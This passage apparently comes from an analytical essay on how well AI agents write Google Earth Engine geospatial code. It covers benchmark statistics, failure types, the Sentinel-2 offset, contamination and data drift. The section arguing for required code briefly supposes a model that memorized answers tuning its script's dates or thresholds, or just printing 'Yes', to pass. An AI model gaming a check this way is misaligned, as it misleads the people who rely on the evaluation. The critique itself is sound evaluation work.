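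Slonim and colleagues report that last score as 84.8 ± 1.3, which looks far more precise. The 1.3 is the standard deviation across three runs on the same 44 questions. The figures fit runs with 37, 37 and 38 correct answers, so it reflects a difference of one question. It measures how much the score varies when the agent repeats this test, not how well the agent would do on 44 other questions.

An agent can get nearly the same total in every run while answering different questions correctly. If three runs get 37, 37 and 38 questions right, as many as 37 questions could be right in all three, or as few as 24 if the agent fails different ones each time. The share of questions answered correctly in all three runs could therefore be anywhere from 55% to 84%, and only question-by-question results would show the actual figure.

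The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. GeoKTools has 220 test questions built from 74 templates, and an agent that misunderstands a template will tend to fail every question from it. For a score of 86%, 220 independent questions would give a margin of about 5 points. If questions from the same template always passed or failed together, the margin would be 8 points or more. None of these margins covers faulty reference solutions or an overly strict checker, which can shift a score by the same amount regardless of the number of tasks.

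### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 114 of 349 GISAgentBench tasks and Claude 4.6 Opus solved 103, a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Because both models attempted the same tasks, we can use a paired comparison, which counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed, since the rest don't help show which model is better. If the models had attempted separate sets of 349 tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, too large to tell the models apart.

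If the models were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. (This is the idea behind McNemar's test.) The totals fix the difference at 11 tasks but leave the split open, and the split decides how strong the evidence is:

| Only Gemini solved | Only Claude solved | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|
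| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 21 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 61 | 50 | 0.34 |

In the first row, Gemini is almost certainly better on tasks like these, while the difference in the last row could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish the two cases from a table of averages alone. Publishing a file with each model's result on each task takes almost no effort and would let any reader make the comparison. With six models there are 15 pairs to compare, so one or two will probably look convincing by chance if readers take every p-value below 0.05 at face value.

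Pairing matters less when the gap is larger than any plausible margin of error, like the 70-point gap on CBGB between Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools and Google's agent running on the same model.

### What to report with a score

Two scores on the same benchmark can come from quite different tests. The four evaluations below report most of their settings, and they differ on nearly all of those settings.

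| | AutoGEEval | *GeoJSEval* | GISAgentBench | Slonim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per task | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Temperature | 0.2; default for reasoning models | 0.2; default for reasoning models | 0 | default |
| Main limits | 4,096 output tokens | 16,384 output tokens | 50 tool calls | 100 model calls, 30 minutes |
| Model sees results and can revise | no | no | yes | yes, if it has tools |
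| Cost figures | tokens and time | tokens and time | tokens | dollars per question |

**Runs and attempts.** Repeating Pothuri and colleagues' single run could give different results even though they set the temperature to 0, because the companies that host the models don't let users fix the random seed and may update a model without changing its name. A benchmark may also let a model try a question again and count the best result. Slonim and colleagues allowed one attempt per question, while the original CBGB test allowed up to three, which is one reason they warn against comparing the scores. On AutoGEEval, allowing three attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's score by about 5 points and o3-mini's by 12.

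The best temperature depends on k. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. Wu and colleagues describe poor stability as a bottleneck for reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). However, they left those models at their default temperatures, which are often higher than the 0.2 they used for the other models. Some of the instability may come from that difference.

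**Limits.** A cap on output tokens can hurt reasoning models in particular if their reasoning counts towards it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trailed DeepSeek-V3 on AutoGEEval, where the limit was 4,096 tokens, and led it on GeoJSEval, where the limit was 16,384. The benchmarks differ in other ways, so this only suggests that the limit mattered, but it is a good reason to report how many answers hit the limit. GISAgentBench's cap of 50 tool calls is generous for most tasks, but for the task with the longest reference solution, it leaves an agent only seven calls for inspecting the data and correcting mistakes.

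Evaluators should report whether the model saw error messages or intermediate results, because the test is easier when a model can repair its code. The wording of the request also matters. Slonim and colleagues put "Do the following in 'best effort' mode:" before every question so that refusals wouldn't count as failures of reasoning. In Google's full agent, the phrase also activates instructions to look for substitute data, while for the other systems it is only a request not to decline.

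GISAgentBench runs used between 275,000 tokens per task (GPT-5.4) and 829,000 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), so one pass through all 349 tasks takes roughly 100 to 290 million tokens per model. This helps explain why each model got only one pass. With a fixed total number of runs, adding tasks usually reduces the margin of error more than repeating them, but a few repeats are still needed to measure how consistent a model is.

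Time and tokens also have to be counted over the same number of attempts as the score. For AutoGEEval's efficiency measures, Wu and colleagues average time and tokens over the five generations and divide pass@5 by each average. This divides a five-attempt score by the time or tokens used in one attempt, which makes models that need several tries look more efficient than they are.

Slonim and colleagues report the model's cost per question, including failed runs but excluding charges for services such as Earth Engine. On CBGB with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model with only basic tools got 13.6% of questions right and cost $0.51 per question, because it spent heavily on unproductive searches. Google's agent got 84.8% right and cost $0.15 per question.

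Dividing cost by accuracy can hide the risk to users who can't check the answers. The same model without any tools cost 2.5 cents per question and got 14.4% right, or about 17 cents per correct answer, compared with about 18 cents for Google's agent. The two are about equally good value by this measure, but the model without tools gives about six wrong answers for every right one, and the user can't tell which are right.

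## What goes wrong in the generated scripts

A faulty version of the Flevoland script can stop with an error message, for instance because Earth Engine has no dataset under the name it uses. It can run to the end and return nothing, or return the wrong type of result, such as a dictionary when the task requires a number. It can also return a wrong number that looks ordinary. An agent has a good chance of repairing a crash or a missing result, because a program can detect either one without knowing the right answer. When the script returns an ordinary-looking wrong number, the agent has no sign that anything needs repair.

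### Crashes and wrong types

Wu and colleagues automatically sort failures in AutoGEEval into four types. A syntax error is invalid Python, such as code with a missing bracket. A parameter error is valid Python that fails when it runs because an argument is missing or a function, dataset or band doesn't exist. An invalid answer comes from code that runs but returns the wrong value or type. A network error is a server error that persists after three retries.

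The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that fall into each category, for ten of the 18 models. The last column estimates how many attempts in 100 end in an invalid answer, by multiplying the share of errors that are invalid answers by the model's failure rate on the first attempt.

| Model | Parameter | Invalid answer | Syntax | Network | Invalid answers per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
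| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 55.7 | 37.2 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 13 |
| o3-mini | 67.8 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.8 | 31.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 26.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Code Llama 7B | 80.0 | 18.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.2 | 20.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.8 | 26.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 | 14.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.7 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 6 |
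| GeoCode-GPT-7B | 77.2 | 9.5 | 13.1 | 0.1 | 4 |

Parameter errors are the largest category for every model. Wu and colleagues conclude that models lack knowledge of Earth Engine's dataset paths, band names and coordinate formats. That may be true, but this benchmark provides only weak evidence for it, because the test supplies the image and the band names. Many of these errors are more likely to be calls to nonexistent functions or calls with the wrong arguments.

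A low share of invalid answers isn't necessarily a good sign, because a script can fail before it returns any answer. Qwen2.5-3B fails two-thirds of the tasks on the first attempt, mostly in this way. GeoCode-GPT-7B, which is Code Llama 7B with extra training on geospatial code, has about half the original model's share of invalid answers but far more syntax errors.

The invalid answers also combine wrong types with wrong values. A function that returns a list instead of a number is easy to catch, and the next line of a program will often fail on it. Returning 0.53 instead of 0.80 is a silent error. AutoGEEval doesn't separate the two, so the last column is only a rough upper limit on the silent errors that its checker caught.

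### Invented catalogue names

UnivEARTH is a better test of whether models know the catalogue, because they have to choose among more than 400 image collections on their own. Its two versions used different questions and models, so their failure rates don't show a trend.

In the 2025 version of their study, Kao and colleagues put 140 questions to ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Failure rates ranged from 58.1%, for DeepSeek-V3 given three worked examples, to 96.7%, for Llama 3.3 70B given none. Both figures count scripts that ran but found no data as failures. Models that used wrong dataset names more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.88), but this doesn't show what share of the failures those names caused.

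The ACL 2026 version has 408 questions and newer models. In the main test, each model wrote one script per question, without examples or a chance to revise. Kao and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the failures. These are the outcomes as percentages of all questions:

| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Ran, but no usable result | Error in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.0 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
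| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 9.6 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 | 33.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5 | 13.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.0 | 13.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 17.0 | 8.4 | 28.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16.7 | 12.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 | 5.9 | 22.6 | 60.8 |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate of the eight models, at over 44%. The paper's summary describes these failures as code that "fails to run", but about half were scripts that ran and then found no images for the date or place, masked every pixel, or ended with an invalid number. Kao and colleagues had checked that Earth Engine holds suitable data for each question, so most of these scripts probably used the wrong dataset or dates, or removed too much of the image as cloud.

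The invented dataset names look convincing. One script used `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/SR`, while the real collection is `LANDSAT/LC08/C02/T1_L2`. Another put `NASA/` in front of `TRMM/3B43V7`, a real rainfall dataset. Both follow the catalogue's general pattern, and someone reading the script could easily miss the errors.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a full breakdown of its failures. Of its 138 scripts with errors in the code, 58 used a dataset that doesn't exist, 39 used a band that doesn't exist, and 41 had some other error. Invented dataset names were the most common cause of crashes, but even more scripts, 64, failed because they found no images.

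Newer agents still run into errors but can usually work around them. In October 2026, Slonim and colleagues found that Google's agent had execution failures in 29.0% of UnivEARTH cases, averaged over Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent still answered 98.1% of the questions correctly, although by then a model could answer most of them from memory.

### The Sentinel-2 offset

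Earth Engine datasets often store values that need converting before use. In one UnivEARTH run, Claude 4.5 Sonnet forgot to multiply by a dataset's scale factor of 0.01 and reported an obviously wrong temperature of 1,723.29°C. Failing to correct for the constant added to values in newer Sentinel-2 files is a similar mistake, but much harder to notice.

A script that uses the older collection, `COPERNICUS/S2_SR`, instead of the harmonized one leaves the extra 1000 in both bands. The two constants cancel in the difference but add 2000 to the sum:

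wrong NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red + 2000)

The index therefore shrinks towards zero, most of all over dark surfaces, where 2000 is large compared with the true sum. The values below are made up but realistic.

| Surface | Red | Near-infrared | Correct NDVI | NDVI with the offset left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy crop | 400 | 3600 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Dark conifer forest | 200 | 2000 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
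| Dry bare soil | 2000 | 2600 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

All the wrong values lie between −1 and 1, so they pass a range check. An NDVI of 0.53 is also quite believable for a crop, which could be thin, late or short of water. The error also reverses the order of the forest and the crop. The forest's NDVI is slightly higher than the crop's in the correct column but clearly lower in the wrong one.

Comparisons over time can go wrong more seriously. If a script uses the older collection to compare July 2021 with July 2025, and the 2021 scenes were processed under the old rules, the value for an unchanged crop would fall from 0.80 to 0.53, which looks like a failed harvest.

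Even a model trained on descriptions of the offset may write a script that subtracts 1000 from the harmonized collection, where Google has already removed it. The crop's red value then becomes −600. Earth Engine's `normalizedDifference` masks any pixel with a negative input, so the average leaves out the healthy crop. If the field has a bare patch like the soil in the table, the script will return that patch's NDVI, which the extra subtraction has changed to 0.23, as the mean for the field.

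A script that uses `COPERNICUS/S2_SR` without a correction produces no error message, and neither does one that subtracts 1000 from the harmonized version. A simple automatic rule could flag both, but somebody has to know about the problem to write the rule, and Earth Engine has more than 1,000 datasets with conventions of their own.

### Missing steps and tagged pitfalls

The agents in GISAgentBench receive their data and choose from 128 working tools, so they have few opportunities to invent names. Most of their remaining errors are in method. Pothuri and colleagues labelled the diagnostic notes on 1,381 wrong runs from July 2026, about 87% of the six models' failures. A run could get several labels, so the shares total more than 100%.

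| Label | Share of wrong runs, % |
|---|---|
| Required operation missing | 28.3 |
| Operations in the wrong order | 18.4 |
| Steps repeated or undone without progress | 14.4 |
| All operations present, cause unknown | 14.1 |
| Task that every model fails alike | 13.8 |
| Wrong tool chosen | 13.4 |
| Required file never written | 9.9 |
| Parameter or formula error | 7.8 |
| Tool failure with no recovery | 3.4 |
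| Missing or wrong CRS conversion | 2.8 |

Another 16.8% of the notes didn't fit any label, and two rare labels are left out here.

The most common ordering error is to compute slope from an elevation grid and then resample the result to a new pixel size, instead of resampling the elevations first. Both orders run and produce a slope map, but the slope values differ. Scripts also use the wrong tool. A typical example is using a plain spatial join, which only matches features by location, when the task also requires summing or averaging the matched values.

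Pothuri and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at planning, and much less often within a single call. The evidence only partly supports this. The labels rely heavily on the sequence of tool names, which can show that a step is missing but not that a setting is wrong. The runs with an unknown cause performed every required operation in a valid order, so many may contain wrong settings. If all did, parameter and formula errors would rise from 7.8% to about 22%. The 13.8% on tasks that every model fails may also reflect faults in the tasks, so they aren't reliable evidence about the agents.

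The experts' pitfall tags allow another comparison. Averaged over the six models, the success rate was 0.238.

| Pitfall | Success with the tag | Success without it, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty shapes | 0.152 | 0.279 |
| CRS mismatch | 0.220 | 0.279 |
| Missing pixels | 0.241 | 0.237 |

Faulty shapes, such as polygons that cross themselves, are clearly associated with failure. The difference in success rate for CRS mismatch is much smaller, and it could partly be chance or reflect other differences between the tasks. Tasks with unclear boundaries or mismatched units had success rates of 0.269 to 0.277, above the average. Of the tags that Pothuri and colleagues describe as predictive of failure, only the one for faulty shapes predicts it well.

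CRS problems do little damage, even though they are the best-known pitfall in geospatial programming. One likely reason is that the tasks name the required CRS and agents have a tool for the conversion. A user who just asks for "the area of each field" doesn't name a CRS.

### Error feedback

The simplest repair is to return the error message to the model and ask for a new script. In the original CBGB tests of 2025, Cardille and colleagues found that models given this feedback tended to do consistently better, and the best of them scored 71%.

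Kao and colleagues tested feedback in both versions of UnivEARTH, with very different results. In the 2025 version, three rounds of feedback lowered most models' accuracy and raised none by more than 0.8 percentage points. In the ACL 2026 version, two rounds raised accuracy by 23 to 26 points. The later test used newer models, but it also asked for a revision only when a script had failed to produce a result, so a model couldn't spoil a script that already worked.

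The last column below, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of right answers among the scripts that returned an answer.

| Model | Right answers, % | Wrong answers, % | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40.0 → 64.5 | 15.7 → 26.0 | 72% → 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 → 59.8 | 9.6 → 15.7 | 79% → 79% |
| GPT-5 | 33.1 → 59.3 | 12.0 → 21.8 | 73% → 73% |

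Feedback got many more scripts to finish, but their answers were no more likely to be right than before. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave a wrong answer to 26% of the questions with feedback, up from 16% without it. These extra wrong answers partly offset the benefit for a user who can see a crash but can't check a result. The share of flawed scripts is probably even higher, because a script that uses the wrong band or threshold can still produce the right "yes" or "no".

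The benefit of feedback also depends on what the error message contains. In a separate test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, three rounds of replanning cut the share of runs with nonexistent bands from 9.6% to 1.5%, but the share with nonexistent datasets fell only from 14.2% to 10.3%. A likely explanation is that Earth Engine can list an image's real bands when a script requests a wrong one. For a wrong dataset, it reports only that the dataset can't be found or opened, so the model has to guess again.

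### Documentation and training

Looking up the right name should fix that problem. Kao and colleagues had models choose a satellite instrument, then gave them its exact collection names and bands. For questions about MODIS, a NASA instrument, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's code errors fell from 29.0% to 15.4%. For VIIRS, a newer instrument of the same type, they fell from 23.5% to zero, and accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.5%.

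The VIIRS result is weaker than it looks because the comparison seems to use different sets of questions, one of them very small. The percentages fit 13 right answers out of 34 without documentation and 8 out of 13 with it. The drop in code errors is still believable, since it agrees with what Jain and colleagues found for cloud services. But 23.1% of the VIIRS answers were wrong even with the documentation. A list of names and bands doesn't specify which dates to compare or how strict a cloud mask should be.

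Documentation could prevent the Sentinel-2 mistake if it included the note about the offset and the model acted on it. A search that returns only function descriptions would miss the note, because it is in the dataset's documentation. The function involved, `normalizedDifference`, works as described.

Extra training had a similar effect to feedback. In the 2025 work, Kao and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic Earth Engine examples, after filtering out incorrect code. Between the first and last of four saved versions, its failure rate fell from 72.6% to 61.1%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 58%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

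### Planning and pre-checked tools

Missing steps call for a better plan, but the evidence that planning helps is mixed. *GeoForge* (2026), an agent system for satellite analysis, greatly reduced errors in planning tool use for most of the models tested. The remaining errors were mainly in execution and parameters. Slonim and colleagues compared Google's agent with a version that had the same tools but no upfront plan or guidance on carrying it out. On questions about hazards and crises, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45.6 with the reduced version and 66.0 with the full agent. Without the plan, the model began a third of its runs with only a web search, and most of those runs never reached any geospatial analysis. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score barely rose with the full agent, from 49.4 to 50.0, perhaps because the model followed its plan too rigidly.

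A more drastic solution is to stop the model from writing the analysis code at all. Zhou, Qian and Leung tested this with a system called ESFlow in *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (April 2026). Experts write and check a library of 24 tools for analysing rivers and land water in a climate model. The language model reads a catalogue of the tools and writes a short workflow that names the tools and connects their inputs and outputs. A program checks the workflow against the catalogue and then runs it.

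Six models attempted seven tasks of 3 to 23 steps, with four runs per task. In the comparison condition, the models received the same information about the data but wrote free-form Python. A run that crashed could go back to the model with its error message up to three times.

With the tools, more than 80% of runs succeeded, and three of the models succeeded every time. With free-form Python, only about 5% of runs succeeded. Debugging raised the rate of silent failures in the free-form scripts from about 16% of runs to about 40%, as scripts that had crashed now finished with wrong numbers. One free-form script by GPT-5 did not account for coastal grid cells being partly sea. Its averages for whole river basins were still within 1 to 2% of the reference, and its figure looked professional.

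The 5% success rate is probably too low. To count as a success, a script's final numerical files had to match those of a hand-built workflow bit for bit, but a correct Python script's output can differ in the last decimal place because it adds numbers in a different order. Models that call the same tools as the hand-built workflow don't have this problem. GPT-5's coastal error was real, but some of the other "silent failures" may have been harmless.

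Checked tools also don't guarantee a good result. The best agent in GISAgentBench had 128 of them and solved under a third of the benchmark's tasks. The difference from ESFlow is probably how much each tool does. GISAgentBench's tools perform basic operations, such as making a buffer or clipping a grid, and the agent has to work out the method. An ESFlow workflow of about 15 lines can run hundreds or thousands of lines of expert code, with many of the field's conventions built in.

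For the Flevoland request, an expert could write one tool that takes a field and a month and returns the mean NDVI. The expert would hard-code the harmonized collection, cloud threshold, band order and pixel size. The model could still swap longitude and latitude or choose the wrong month, and a mistake by the expert would affect every user. For a question about soil moisture, the model would need another tool or have to write its own code again.

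## How a geospatial benchmark loses its validity over time

A benchmark's tasks and stored answers usually stay fixed after release, but the models, data and software around them change. New models train on newer text, which may contain the answers. Space agencies reprocess old satellite images, so the same script returns a different number. Google also retires functions and datasets, so code that worked last year may crash. As a result, the same score may mean different things in 2025 and 2026.

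### UnivEARTH without Earth Engine

Contamination means that benchmark answers reach a model through its training data or a web search. UnivEARTH is especially vulnerable to this because its yes/no questions come from public NASA articles that state the findings. In October 2026, Slonim and colleagues tested two Gemini models on the original 140 questions in four set-ups. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs.

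| Set-up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 86.9 | 93.6 |
| With web search, map look-up and offline Python | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| With Google's geospatial tools | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Google's full agent, which also plans | 89.5 | 98.1 |

Only the last two set-ups had access to Earth Engine. In the second, the models answered 95.6% of the questions without running any code. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with a web search than as part of the full agent, which opened its Earth Engine tools for 59% of the questions. Slonim and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer separates systems that can analyse satellite data from those that can't. They are clearly right about these 140 questions, asked in this way.

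Slonim and colleagues contrast these results with about 33% for the best systems in the original test, which makes the change look much bigger than it was. In the original test, a model had to write Earth Engine code, and a script that crashed or found no data counted as a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of two models that reached 33.0%, failed in this way on 59.8% of the questions and answered 81.3% of the rest correctly. Slonim and colleagues asked only for the answer and told models to make their best effort. So the 33% mostly reflects whether the code ran, while the 86.9% reflects what Gemini 3.1 Pro could recall or work out.

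### What models already knew in 2025

Kao and colleagues tested models without tools in an appendix to the 2025 version of their paper. When the models had to choose yes or no, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 83.8%. That setup is the closest match to the 2026 test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only three points higher, a difference of about four questions out of 140. Most of the answers were therefore available without satellite data when the benchmark came out.

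This was easy to miss because the paper's conclusion gives a much lower figure, 49.0%, for models without internet access. That figure comes from a second test, in which the models could also answer "inconclusive", and most of them did so for most questions.

| Model, no tools | Right, yes or no only, % | Right, "inconclusive" allowed, % | Answered "inconclusive", % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8 | 41.9 | 54.3 |
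| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.4 | 17.1 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 18.1 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5 | 1.7 | 97.6 |

The second test rewards caution, so it can badly underestimate how many questions a model can answer correctly. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answers in both tests to the questions it answered in the second, it must have got about 78% of the other questions right when it had to choose, so it declined them mostly out of caution.

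Some of the right answers are lucky guesses, since a coin toss gets half of all yes/no questions right. A simple correction assumes that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × score − 1

By this formula, the share of questions answered from knowledge rather than by guessing was about 1% for GPT-4o mini, 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The formula is crude because guesses based on partial knowledge are right more often than a coin flip. Also, a model that always answers yes is right on every question whose answer is yes, and those may not be half of the total.

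Kao and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 33.3% when there are three options. But "inconclusive" is never the right answer in UnivEARTH, so guessing between the other two options gives about 50%. Neither figure is a fair baseline for the code-based test, because a script can crash without giving an answer, while a guesser always gives one. The ACL 2026 version of the paper nonetheless describes accuracies of around 60% as "only marginally above random chance".

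A model without tools can also answer correctly by guessing, which is not contamination. Anyone with some general knowledge can guess whether Los Angeles had more nitrogen dioxide than San Diego in 2018 and 2019, or whether Cambodia lost forest between 2001 and 2014. But nobody can work out from general knowledge whether the plume from Whakaari, a volcano in New Zealand, drifted south on 7 January 2025. If models without tools also answer questions like this one correctly, they have probably seen the article or the benchmark. New questions help when models have memorized the answers, but do little if the answers are still easy to guess.

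### The case for requiring code

The ACL version by Kao and colleagues appeared in July 2026, three months before the saturation result, so it doesn't respond to that result. It also reports no run without tools. But in both versions, Kao and colleagues hold that a right answer isn't enough unless the model supports it with evidence from satellite data. On this view, Slonim and colleagues removed the part of the test that made it hard.

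That is a good defence of the original design, but requiring code doesn't fully solve the problem. A model that has memorized the answer can adjust the dates or a threshold until its script agrees, or just print "Yes". The ACL version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to determine the final answer from the question, the code and the output. When the output is unclear, Gemini could fill the gap with an answer it has memorized. The 2025 version used GPT-4o mini, which was a safer choice because it had memorized almost none of the answers.

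Checking the numbers behind the answer would be a stronger protection. For a question about snow in California's Tuolumne River Basin, the sample script in the 2025 paper computes snow cover of 0.13% on 1 April 2015 and 45.28% on 1 April 2017. A checker could compare both percentages with stored values. A model might well have memorized that 2015 was a dry year, but it is much less likely to have memorized the 0.13% figure.

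The saturation result also covers only the first 140 questions. The 268 newer questions draw on articles up to 30 September 2025, compared with 10 March 2025 for the first set, so models may know some of the newer material less well. I still expect models to score high without tools, because the questions have the same format and kind of source.

### Reprocessed images and a redrawn boundary

CBGB, the benchmark of 45 Earth Engine questions with numerical answers, is much harder to answer from memory, but its stored answers go out of date. Before their October 2026 runs, Slonim and colleagues found four answers that no longer matched the data. Reprocessing had changed Sentinel-2 images, and in one case the published boundary of a protected area had moved. They stress that the answers were correct when Cardille and colleagues built the benchmark.

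With the old answers to four of the 44 questions in place, a system that did every analysis correctly could have scored at most 90.9%. The systems with Google's geospatial tools scored between 84.8% and 87.9% with the updated answers, so the error from data drift is as large as most of the differences that matter at the top of the table.

Reprocessing means running the archived measurements through newer software, such as a version with a better correction for the atmosphere. The made-up example below shows how this can affect the single pixel from the Flevoland script.

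| | When the makers stored the answer | After reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 400 | 440 |
| Near-infrared | 3600 | 3560 |
| NDVI | 0.80 | 0.78 |

A small correction has moved the red reflectance from 4.0% to 4.4%, although the script and the crop haven't changed. The correct answer is now 0.78, but a checker that compares two significant figures against the old answer, 0.80, rejects it. A model that memorized 0.80 from an old copy of the benchmark passes. Data drift and contamination together can therefore reverse the test's results.

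When a boundary is redrawn, a benchmark's makers have to decide which version a task refers to and put its date in the task. For example, a task might ask how much forest a nature reserve lost between 2001 and 2020, with a stored answer of 1,200 hectares. If the government then enlarges the reserve, the same script might count 1,280 hectares, which rounds to 1,300, and fail. Updating the stored answer would fix the mismatch, but 1,200 may still be the better answer, because the added land wasn't part of the reserve in those years.

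Drift affects yes/no answers much less. A change of 0.02 in NDVI rarely changes the answer to whether a field was greener in July than in May. UnivEARTH's format therefore protects it from small changes in the data but makes guessing easy, while CBGB's answers are harder to guess but more sensitive to those changes.

### Retired functions and datasets

In 2025, Wu and colleagues had to leave 43 Earth Engine functions (or 49, going by their totals) out of AutoGEEval because version updates had deprecated or broken them. That is 3% to 4% of the functions documented at the time, and a single measurement can't show how many functions break per year.

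Removing the broken functions made the benchmark valid on the day of the check. If Google later retires another function, every model will fail that task, even one that makes the same call as the reference solution. The checker would also log the crash as a parameter error, the same category it uses for an invented function name. If 3% of the functions stopped working, the highest possible score would drop by three points, and an error analysis would wrongly attribute the drop to the models.

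Changes that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. For example, an old reference solution that masks clouds with the `QA60` band can run without an error but produce a useless result for images from the period of about two years in which that band has no data. Dataset names can also change. `MODIS/061/MCD19A2_GRANULES` includes a version number, so a script that uses this name would break if Google moved to a new version and removed the old one.

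Renaming also changes what a test of memory measures. Older training data has no examples of a new name, so a model with recent training data could beat an older one that knows just as much about satellite images. Looking up the current name helps, but finding a function in Google's documentation doesn't guarantee that it works, since the functions that Wu and colleagues removed were all documented there.

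### Runs without tools

Running the same model without tools is the easiest way to check whether a benchmark still requires it to do the work. Slonim and colleagues did this for all four of their benchmarks. Each benchmark is scored differently, so scores are comparable only within a row. Scores are out of 100, with Gemini 3.1 Pro listed first and Gemini 3.8 Flash second.

| Benchmark | Answer format | Model alone | Google's full agent |
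|---|---|---|---|
| UnivEARTH | yes or no | 86.9 / 93.6 | 89.5 / 98.1 |
| GeoKTools | names and numbers, partial credit | 37.1 / 40.5 | 81.6 / 85.9 |
| CBGB | number, two significant figures | 14.4 / 12.9 | 84.8 / 86.4 |
| GeoExpertQueries | open-ended analysis, graded by a judge | 0.0 / 0.0 | 47.6 / 62.7 |

The scores in the last row are zero because the judge gives no credit for answers from memory, so they don't show that the models knew nothing. The CBGB figures are more informative. Without tools, the two models matched 24.4% and 22.2% of the easy answers, but of the nine difficult ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched one in each run and Gemini 3.8 Flash matched none.

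A useful control run must require the model to answer, because the option to decline cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 81.4% to 17.1%. It should also include a version with web search. Kao and colleagues tested one in 2025 that excluded pages from NASA's website, where the original articles are. Qwen2.5-72B's score on the yes/no questions still rose from 60.2% to 75.7%, so blocking the source doesn't stop a model from finding the relevant facts elsewhere. CBGB has held up better, even though its questions and evaluation code are public. Web search and the other basic tools left Gemini 3.1 Pro's score about the same, at 13.6%, and raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's only to 19.7%.

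When a model can answer most of a benchmark's questions without tools, changing the answer format is a better repair than deleting those questions. For UnivEARTH, deleting every question that Gemini 3.8 Flash answered without tools in a single run would leave about nine of the 140. Some of the nine would probably have faulty stored answers, so the remaining test would be tiny and unreliable.

A low score without tools doesn't rule out every kind of memorization. A model may have memorized a published script that computes the mean NDVI of a field without having memorized the value itself. A run without tools can't detect this, and whether it should count against the model depends on what the benchmark is for.

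### Withheld questions and new places

Benchmark makers can also keep some questions secret. Slonim and colleagues published 25 of the 101 problems in GeoExpertQueries and 85 of the 305 questions in GeoKTools, and withheld the rest for testing. They split GeoKTools by template, so no published question has the same structure as a withheld one. This is sensible because otherwise a model trained on the public questions could do well on near-copies in the withheld set.

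Keeping a benchmark's questions secret does not stop a model from learning the facts behind them. One published GeoKTools question asks for the county in Nebraska that is farthest from Carhenge, a roadside attraction, and for the median age there in 2019. The answers are Richardson County and 47.7. A model may have learned both from census tables and maps without having seen the question. On the withheld questions, the models without tools still scored 37.1 and 40.5, partly because near misses earned partial credit. Similarly, the NASA articles behind UnivEARTH's questions would still have been public if the questions had been kept secret.

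Withholding the questions also makes errors harder to find, because outsiders can't check for ambiguous questions or outdated answers and have to trust the organization that runs the test. In this case Google wrote the questions, ran the evaluation and built the agent that did best. Testing another company's hosted model also means sending that company the questions, which weakens the secrecy a little each time. An independent group could hold the questions and publish an audit of a random sample, then retire that sample.

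Moving problems to new places, as Pothuri and colleagues did, offers some protection when the benchmark is released. But they plan to publish all their tasks, reference solutions and output files, and later models may train on this material. They could extend the protection by keeping a seventh area private and moving some of the tasks there. Each move needs new reference solutions and another expert review, so monthly moves would be impractical.

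### Frozen copies and recomputed answers

GISAgentBench's 92 fixed input files protect it from data drift as long as someone can run the old software, but they also mean the agent doesn't have to find data itself.

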